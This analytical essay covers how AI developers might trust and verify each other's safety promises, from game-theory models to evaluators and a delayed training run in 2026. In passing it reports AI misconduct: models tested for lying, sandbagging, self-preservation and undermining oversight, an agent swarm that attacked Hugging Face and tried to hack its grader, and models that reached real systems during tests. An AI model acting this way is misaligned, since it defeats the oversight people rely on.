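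With these values, this backfire affects only firms that are between about 7 and 12 per cent sure of each other. The percentages are so low because the example assumes that continued racing would cause a disaster after one year on average. If the hazard rate falls from 1 a year to 0.6, the confidence a firm needs to stop first, with a one-year delay, rises from 11 per cent to about 25 per cent. Even if monitoring delivered news instantly, firms less than about 5 per cent sure of each other would still race.

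In his newsletter, *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark draws the lesson "trust, but verify" from the paper. He calls for companies to share information about their AI development and for tools to check it, as in nuclear arms control. The model supports his proposal if the checks are fast. It gives less support to a modest improvement between companies that deeply distrust each other, which could leave them worse off than before.

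Inspection can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying but not so much that they threaten its security. AI developers have a similar problem. A rival that could watch every training run would know whether a developer had slowed down, but it would also learn trade secrets that would help it catch up.

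### Users who stop checking

Users, as well as rivals, can discourage a developer from cutting corners. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with an AI developer repeatedly and can pay to check whether its system is safe. As in Perret and colleagues' model, trust means checking less. Some users never adopt the system, some adopt it without checking, some check every time, and some stop checking closely after several good results. Users and developers tend to copy whichever strategies have done well.

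In the long run, users may reject unsafe systems, widely adopt unsafe systems, or widely adopt safe ones. The good outcome, wide adoption of safe systems, occurs when the penalty for releasing an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of making it safe and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

In this model, too much trust can give developers a reason to be unsafe. Suppose that a developer earns 10 from each round in which someone uses its system, that safety costs 2, that the penalty for an unsafe system is only 1, and that each user could stay for 20 rounds. A safe developer makes 8 a round. An unsafe one makes 9 a round from users who never check, but users who do check leave after one round, so it averages only 0.45 a round from them over the 20 rounds. It therefore earns more by being unsafe if more than 88 per cent of users never check. As long as developers are safe, users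 who skip the checks save money and others copy them, so the share who never check rises towards 88 per cent. Cheap checks slow this rise, and with a penalty above 2, a developer earns more by being safe even if nobody checks.

The model leaves out competition between developers, so it cannot show whether users' checks would help rivals trust one another. Such checks might help, because a developer that would lose its customers by cutting corners has less to gain from racing.

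### Reading conduct as a signal

A developer's published principles may not reveal its intentions. Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that explicit commitments signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than those that do not. Observers can also learn from anything else a company visibly does or fails to do, even if the company did not intend it as a signal.

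Rosenstock suggests asking how easily someone could send a signal without doing what it stands for. An independent audit is harder to fake than a press release, though a company that knows which questions the auditor will ask can prepare for those alone. Once companies are rewarded for their scores on a safety test, they may work on the score and neglect what it was supposed to measure. People can also draw different conclusions from the same signal. A detailed report on how a company tested a powerful new system may reassure a regulator that the company is cautious, while leading a rival to conclude that it has fallen behind.

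Costly signals are more convincing, but Rosenstock warns that they may be incompatible with competitive success. The worked estimate shows when this happens. An honest developer would spend up to $20 billion to prove that it can be trusted. If a dishonest developer could gain $10 billion by racing against a rival that trusted it, the honest one must spend more than that on proof. If the dishonest developer could gain $25 billion, it would be willing to spend more than the honest one, so wasting money could not distinguish them.

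A penalty for breaking the promise could still work. A developer that would get $25 billion from cheating and $20 billion from mutual restraint would gain only $5 billion by cheating, so a $6 billion penalty would deter it if someone could detect the cheating and collect the money.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but several companies are developing frontier AI. If a developer has four rivals and is 80 per cent sure that each will not race, it can be only 41 per cent sure that none will, assuming their choices are independent. To be 60 per cent sure that none will, it must be 88 per cent sure of each. The problem is smaller if one rival racing alone would do little damage, or if the rivals tend to follow one another. Fudenberg and Koh say their result for firms that immediately see when another stops extends to more than two firms. They also suspect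 that if firms close behind the leader add to the danger, one firm's exit could make racing safer for the others and encourage them to continue.

The race could also end. Askell and colleagues think it may go on indefinitely, with companies competing to stay ahead, which would give them a future relationship to protect. But if developers expect a sudden advance to give one developer a permanent lead, they have little reason to protect their reputations after that point.

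Many models assume that developers can see what their rivals are doing, or will find out eventually. In practice, companies have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version of its model in which new capabilities stay hidden until a company deploys them. A longer delay lets a cheating company build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes it harder to keep both to a safe pace. Katzke and Futerman expect the huge data centres behind a superintelligence project to be easy to spot, but an observer who sees the building can't tell whether the chips inside are serving customers or training the next system. Companies might also disagree about what counts as cheating. Askell and colleagues admit that their simple choice between cooperating and defecting ignores partial cooperation, vague agreements, and companies that neglect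 safety without realising it.

The $10 billion in the worked estimate is a benefit to the developer, not to society. Mutual restraint could harm customers if companies used it as an excuse to compete less and charge more, which is one reason antitrust law matters here. But restraint could also be worth far more to outsiders than to the developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits from a disaster, and the economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $100 billion and everybody else $10 trillion. A developer that considers only its own loss counts about a hundredth of the harm, so it may refuse to pay for trust that would be well worth the price to everyone else.

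## AI developers' promises and joint tests, 2023 to August 2026

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made several public promises about safety. How far a rival should have relied on each one depends on what the company gave up to make it, what it would lose by breaking it, who could check it, and what happened afterward. A promise is cheap talk if the company loses nothing by making or breaking it, but a reliable penalty for breaking it gives the company a reason to keep it.

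### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date, over the next four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

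Making the promise required little of OpenAI, but keeping it would have required a lot, because chips used for safety research cannot train the next product at the same time. OpenAI would contribute in instalments, and nothing forced it to continue, which is the weakness Quek noticed in instalment costs. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so the company could benefit from the promise immediately.

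The wording could also be read in more than one way. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity in 2023 and doubles it every year. If it reserves 20 units throughout, safety research gets 20 per cent of capacity in the first year but only 2.5 per cent in the fourth. If it instead spreads one year's use of those 20 units evenly over four years, the share falls from 5 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Someone who remembered only the headline might have expected safety research to get 20 per cent of all capacity in every year.

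In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised computing power. Quartz, summarising that report, wrote that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 per cent.

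The sources were anonymous, but their accounts agreed, and it is hard to see why a company that meant to keep the promise would have refused so many requests. OpenAI has a technical defence, since the four years do not end until July 2027 and work by other teams might count towards the 20 per cent. It had said that it expected many teams to contribute. An outsider would need OpenAI's own records to settle the matter.

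Employees could see the shortfall, and OODA Loop reported that the refusals were among the issues that pushed several team members to resign. One of them, Leike, said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time. OpenAI lost the people it had chosen to lead the work, but it paid no fine and had no obligation to provide the missing computing power.

### Sixteen signatures at the White House

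In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Signing could require very little of a company. The July version covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company behind its competitors could sign and have nothing to do. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version set a penalty for breaking it, and nobody had the job of checking compliance.

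Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its models. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

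| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% each |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the average cannot exceed 21 per cent when 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

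A zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because the companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight. A company that protected its model weights well, for example, might reasonably not disclose how. Some high marks were also undeserved. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because their models produced neither.

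Rosenstock's test for a commitment was whether companies that make it behave better than those that do not. Wang and colleagues could not apply this test because they scored only signatories. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent, but the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. The signatures may therefore show which companies already did much of this work, and may not have caused them to do more.

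### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

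Anthropic did spend money and effort on keeping part of this promise. In May 2025 it activated stricter protections, including filters to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and by early 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

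Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise was ever tested. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Existing protections stayed, but the strongest future safeguards became recommendations.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave competition as the official reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that it could not meet some of the higher security standards alone.

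The company had also found it harder than expected to tell when a model had reached a danger level. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence might not persuade any others to pause.

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the fullest defence. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword" because it makes the wrong action harder if the company predicted the future well, but the right action harder if it did not. Williams and Freund explain one way a rigid commitment can go wrong. If declaring a model dangerous would trigger a ruinous pause, the company has a reason not to declare it dangerous.

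Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might make sense if Anthropic could be assured that everyone else would do the same, but he does not think that is plausible. In terms of the trust threshold, he thinks rivals are too unlikely to hold back for a pause to be worth the risk. Better evidence about rivals could in principle change that judgement.

Critics agreed with some of this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he complained that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he argued that a company should be held to account for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes him and argues that people relied on the promise, so future agreements with Anthropic,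 and between AI companies generally, will be harder to reach. Mowshowitz also credits the company for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the promise later.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. The second version said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Karnofsky admits that people could easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company probably gained from it, since a worried researcher would be more willing to join a developer that had promised to stop. A rival who read the exception closely should have trusted the pledge less from the start.

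### Who may change a promise

In the previous section's worked estimate, a developer gained $20 billion if it and its rival both held back and lost $30 billion if it held back alone, with racing counted as zero. Suppose the rival has an even chance of holding back if it trusts the developer's promise to do the same. An unbreakable promise is then worse than racing, with the same expected loss of $5 billion as before. A promise the developer can withdraw at any time is no better than racing, because the rival won't rely on it.

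A promise to hold back only if the rival does would be worth $10 billion, since the developer would collect the gain and avoid the loss. But if the developer itself decides whether the rival is holding back, the rival may reasonably fear that the developer will find an excuse to break the promise. An outside judge would help, even if the judge made some mistakes. If the judge failed to notice a racing rival one time in five, the developer would lose $3 billion on average, and the promise would be worth $7 billion. It would still be worth making unless the judge missed more than two-thirds of such cases.

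Version 3.0 contains conditional promises of this kind. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor close to having such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them. The second condition is hard to meet because it covers every such competitor. If there were four and their conduct were independent, Anthropic would need to be about 97 per cent sure of each one to be 90 per cent sure of them all. If Anthropic is level with three careful rivals and one reckless one, neither promise requires it to wait.

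Anthropic judges whether these conditions hold. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, approved the February change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which relayed a report in TIME. The company can publish a change on the day it takes effect, so a rival that had slowed down because it relied on the old text might get no warning. The policy had already reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

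The promise would be easier to trust if an outsider had to agree that the conditions had changed, or if changes to it took effect only after several months' notice. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals. These would be less impressive than a promise to pause, but a company would be less likely to need to abandon them.

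### Two rivals test each other

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. The public could already use these models (OpenAI, 2025), so neither company had to show its rival an unreleased system.

Anthropic's researchers tested OpenAI's models with some safeguards outside the models switched off. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for flattery, self-preservation, whistleblowing and willingness to help people do harm. They also tested whether the models could undermine safety tests and human oversight. The situations were simulated and often extreme, so the results show how a model may behave under pressure but don't measure how often it misbehaves with ordinary users.

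Models built to reason step by step, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, generally resisted attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a conversational model, was easier to trick, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reported that reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of lying or deliberately underperforming in 13 scenarios designed to tempt them to do so.

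Neither company came out ahead on every result. VentureBeat reported that o3 was better aligned than Claude, a finding that must have been uncomfortable for Anthropic to publish. OpenAI had to accept Anthropic's public account of GPT-4.1's weaknesses. Each company also gave the other a chance to exaggerate its faults and revealed something about how it tests for danger. They published on the same day, so neither had to face public embarrassment first.

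The losses were limited, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared and said the new model had substantially reduced problems such as flattery, so customers could consider some of the criticism outdated. If either company had misused its access or published unfair results, the other could have refused to take part again, and outsiders with access to the same models could have repeated at least some of the tests.

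The tests did not slow anyone down, so a developer that intended to race could also have taken part. The early weeks of Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing were similar, since an aggressor could also have stopped testing for that long without much loss. But the joint tests did show that two competitors could give each other access and publish unwelcome findings without ending the arrangement. That experience is useful to anyone who wants them to inspect something more sensitive.

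### Sharing warnings

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives its members repeated chances to cooperate when little is at stake. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members spent about a year working out with their lawyers what they could share, then signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* and *FMF Information Sharing*.

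The agreement provides for voluntary sharing of information about weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) and better safety procedures.

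A company that warns its rivals about a jailbreak gives up little, and next month it may need a warning from them. Such exchanges are the first step in the earlier model of starting small. But cheating is hard to detect. If one member finds 20 serious flaws in a year and reports 12, the others cannot tell it apart from a member that found only 12. The evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum itself. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, so outsiders do not know how its members enforce it, if they do at all.

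Small stakes also reveal little unless they grow. Years of exchanging jailbreaks may build useful habits and personal contacts, but they are little evidence of whether a member would delay a model worth billions of dollars. Members have more reason to hold back news of dangerous capabilities than news of jailbreaks, because rivals could learn from it how far ahead they are. In the racing models, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

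### Employees ask for a slower pace

In July 2026, employees of AI developers issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing it could not commit their employers to anything, because employees generally do not decide when their company trains its next model. Employees who signed could also keep working on that model.

A signature can still convey information, because people in a stag hunt have little reason to lie about wanting to cooperate, and an employee who signs may annoy a manager for no private gain. A developer that sees its rival's staff asking for a slower pace learns that some people there want one too, but not whether the people in charge do. In the worked estimate, a developer had to be more than 60 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. If the signatures raised its confidence from 50 to 55 per cent, it would keep racing.

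Employees would send a stronger signal by promising to leave if their company refused a joint slowdown that its rivals had accepted. They would then have something to lose by breaking their word, and the company would risk losing them if it ignored the promise. The resignations at OpenAI in 2024 came too late to get the alignment team its computing power, but the company might have thought harder about refusing the team's requests if it had expected to lose those people.

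## Outside evaluators and a delayed training run: AI developers from September to December 2026

The employees who asked for a slower pace in July had no power to slow their companies down. On 12 September 2026, the head of one of those companies took up their slogan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up the development of new AI since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

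He proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with "ongoing, employee-like access" who would check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would try to bring in China. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but made no such promise about the pace of its own work.

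A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down alone. It loses some staff time and risks some secrets, but it doesn't fall behind its rivals. These are instalment costs, which the company bears for as long as the evaluators stay. If the evaluators can publish what they find, the company also ties its hands, because they can expose a broken promise. A rival might then believe the evaluators' report that a training run had stopped, even though it would not have believed the company.

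Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about the pace and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His promise required no immediate action from OpenAI, and refusing might have looked bad so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, endorsed the idea but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little to reassure rivals, who would see fewer products while research continued in private.

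Governments were less enthusiastic. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back. On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord was voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company's signature did little to show that it would comply. But the accord gave the companies a second standard to meet, looser than employee-like access.

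### What the evaluators may see and publish

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical programmer's blog Tech Trenches, gives the range of METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times, with about 80 per cent of the speed-up coming from Anthropic's own use of AI. It dates the review from 12 August to 29 October. If those dates are right, Anthropic let METR in a month before Amodei pledged to do so.

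On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal data and interviews with staff | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, chosen for each assessment |
| Duration | About eleven weeks | Four months for Apollo's team of six |
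| Publication | A report on 5 November | Two reports from Apollo; some findings from Goodfire |
| Redaction | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI picked all four |

The evaluators are also looking at different things. METR's report on Anthropic measured how fast the company was advancing, which a rival would want to know when deciding whether to slow down. OpenAI's first assessments concern the safety of its models. Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training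 in which a model learns from rewards. A clean result would be good news for everyone, but it would not show Anthropic whether OpenAI had slowed down.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised because, unlike employees, the assessors need a separate grant of access for each question and leave after four months. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which he thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which suggests to him that the company is retreating to the weaker of the two promises.

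OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. It says assessors get what each evaluation needs, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. A company might reasonably start with a narrow trial before opening everything to outsiders. When Apollo's four months end, OpenAI can widen the access, repeat it or let it lapse, and its choice will make it clearer whether this was a trial or a retreat.

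One unusual term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused. A refusal is evidence that OpenAI has something to hide, but the evidence is weaker the more often an innocent company would also refuse. Suppose readers start out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that OpenAI has something to hide. If a guilty company would refuse four requests in five and an innocent one would refuse one in five, a refusal should raise that estimate to 80 per cent. If the innocent company would refuse three in five to protect trade secrets, the estimate should rise only to 57 per cent.

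Heavy redaction creates the same difficulty at Anthropic. Readers who cannot see the best evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, as a lender relies on an adviser who vouches for a borrower. METR risks its reputation if it is wrong. Its main finding also happened to support Amodei's case for limiting how fast AI improves AI, so Anthropic's willingness to see it published is weak evidence of how the company would treat an unwelcome finding.

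Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. Banks cannot choose their supervisors or refuse to have them back, whereas both AI companies chose their evaluators. OpenAI also supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Goodfire may be less exposed to this pressure than its role suggests, since it reportedly turned down a sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion.

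Mowshowitz concludes in a later essay, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that neither company has delivered full employee-like access. He thinks the reason is partly innocent, because even a well-meaning developer has valuable methods to protect. A competitor would still do well to read the terms of access before relying on the phrase "embedded evaluator".

### Six weeks without a training run

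On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted the industry to slow down. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if the safety work was not good enough by January.

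Anthropic's staff had plenty to do in the meantime. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal, and it reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It was also replacing outside software with its own and improving the data and exercises its models learn from.

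Only the large training run stopped. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller research projects had continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models and released two new versions on 9 November.

Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could halve a three-month lead, but only if Anthropic made no progress while it waited. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put the delay into his group's model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the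 effect.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what the delay might have cost. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the delay set that growth back by six weeks, revenue in a quarter of that size would be about $2.6 billion lower. If it set growth back by two and a half days, in line with Lifland's estimate, the loss would be about $170 million. The actual loss was probably nearer the lower figure, because the existing models kept selling and research continued. Anthropic could have covered either loss from the roughly $131 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June.

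Anthropic also did not have to leave its chips idle during the delay. It has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, but it could use that capacity to serve customers or run experiments. It therefore lost only the difference in value between those uses and the training run.

Anthropic cannot recover the six weeks it lost, but a developer that meant to race might well have accepted the same short delay, since it would also want to stop thieves from copying its models. A rival can therefore learn something from the delay about how seriously Anthropic takes security, but rather less about whether it would hold back in a joint slowdown.

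### Who could check the delay

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original schedule, and Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start. A company whose project is running late could say it was being cautious.

Anthropic's account has some independent support. The company had already disclosed on 26 October that it had recently delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft. The disclosure was in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company also warned in the filing that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

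A false statement in a share offering can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so the S-1 constrains what Anthropic can say in a way that the essay does not. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing also came five weeks before Amodei's essay, so he did not invent the delay for the essay, but the filing cannot show when the training run would otherwise have begun.

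An embedded evaluator with access to the records of Anthropic's computing clusters could confirm that no run of that size began before January. Showing that Anthropic could have started in November would be harder, since that depends on whether the data, code and chips were ready. A company that wanted others to verify its restraint without having to know its original plans could announce a limit in advance, such as a date before which it would not use more than a stated amount of computing power on one model.

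### Two weeks' wait and a cap on intelligence

Amodei also announced a smaller restriction that may matter more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for work on safety and security. Amodei would like the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

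Lifland predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI comes to do most AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A two-week wait can have a larger effect than a one-time six-week delay to pre-training because the wait applies again to each new model. For the 60-to-90-day version, he predicts delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. His estimates have very wide margins of error, and he would prefer a longer wait.

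The 14-day rule is a repeated signal that a rival could learn from over time, since Anthropic would have to give up the use of its best tool with every new model. However, Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and can end it. It also decides what counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches points out that the essay assigns nobody to check which projects use the new model during those two weeks. METR or another embedded evaluator could do this fairly easily from records of who ran what.

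A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement. They called for a limit on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Developers would raise the limit as their safety methods improved, but a company would first have to show that it could manage the dangers of the next level. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same.

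Altman and Brockman named no level, date or enforcing body, so nothing OpenAI was then doing could have broken the promise. More concretely, OpenAI has begun to publish the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has promised to continue. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate the figure differently, which makes comparison hard. If they agreed on a method, each could see how far ahead the others were. The models of racing suggest that this might make them hurry in a close race, so the figures would be more reassuring alongside an agreed limit.

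### Why Anthropic might have waited

The simplest explanation for the delay is that Anthropic had security work to do. It gave that reason to investors in October and to the public in November, and a developer has a strong commercial motive to protect a model that will be very expensive to train. The October filing also disclosed that four Anthropic models had reached real computer systems during safety tests, after a testing partner left an internet connection open. Even if no incident prompted the delay, the company had reason to tighten its safeguards.

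Others suspected that Anthropic was courting investors. Some readers had already dismissed the September essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, and Tech Trenches lists several warnings that the company issued around the time of a product launch or funding round. On the day of the second essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45. This one-day rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and funds that follow the MSCI share indexes had to buy them at that day's close.

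In its October filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that the delay could lose them money, which counts somewhat against this theory. The warning was one of many, and an investor could have read it as routine legal caution. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor, as saying that companies going public commonly list a great many risks. The delay made a better impression a month later, in an essay about responsibility.

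Amodei connected the delay to regulation. He presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of five principles he wants Congress to make law, which cover risk assessment, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement, and the pace of development. A company that already follows a rule can tell legislators the rule is workable, and will have less to change if they pass it.

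Reassuring competitors seems to have been at most a secondary purpose. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry, because its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. A developer that needs to be 60 per cent sure of its rival before holding back would not become that sure because of a delay that it cannot check and that the rival had other reasons to make.

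Amodei has a theory of how good conduct spreads that does not require rivals to trust one another. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, better recruits make up for what a developer gives up by behaving well, and its rivals copy it to stop losing them. This would work best for visible practices that require little sacrifice, because a rival would have to lose many recruits before it gave up months of progress to win them back.

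### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules of its industry to keep competitors out. The second essay revived the charge. A company that has just raised $81 billion can bear testing, evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a smaller rival can. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 per cent for a challenger with revenue of $500 million.

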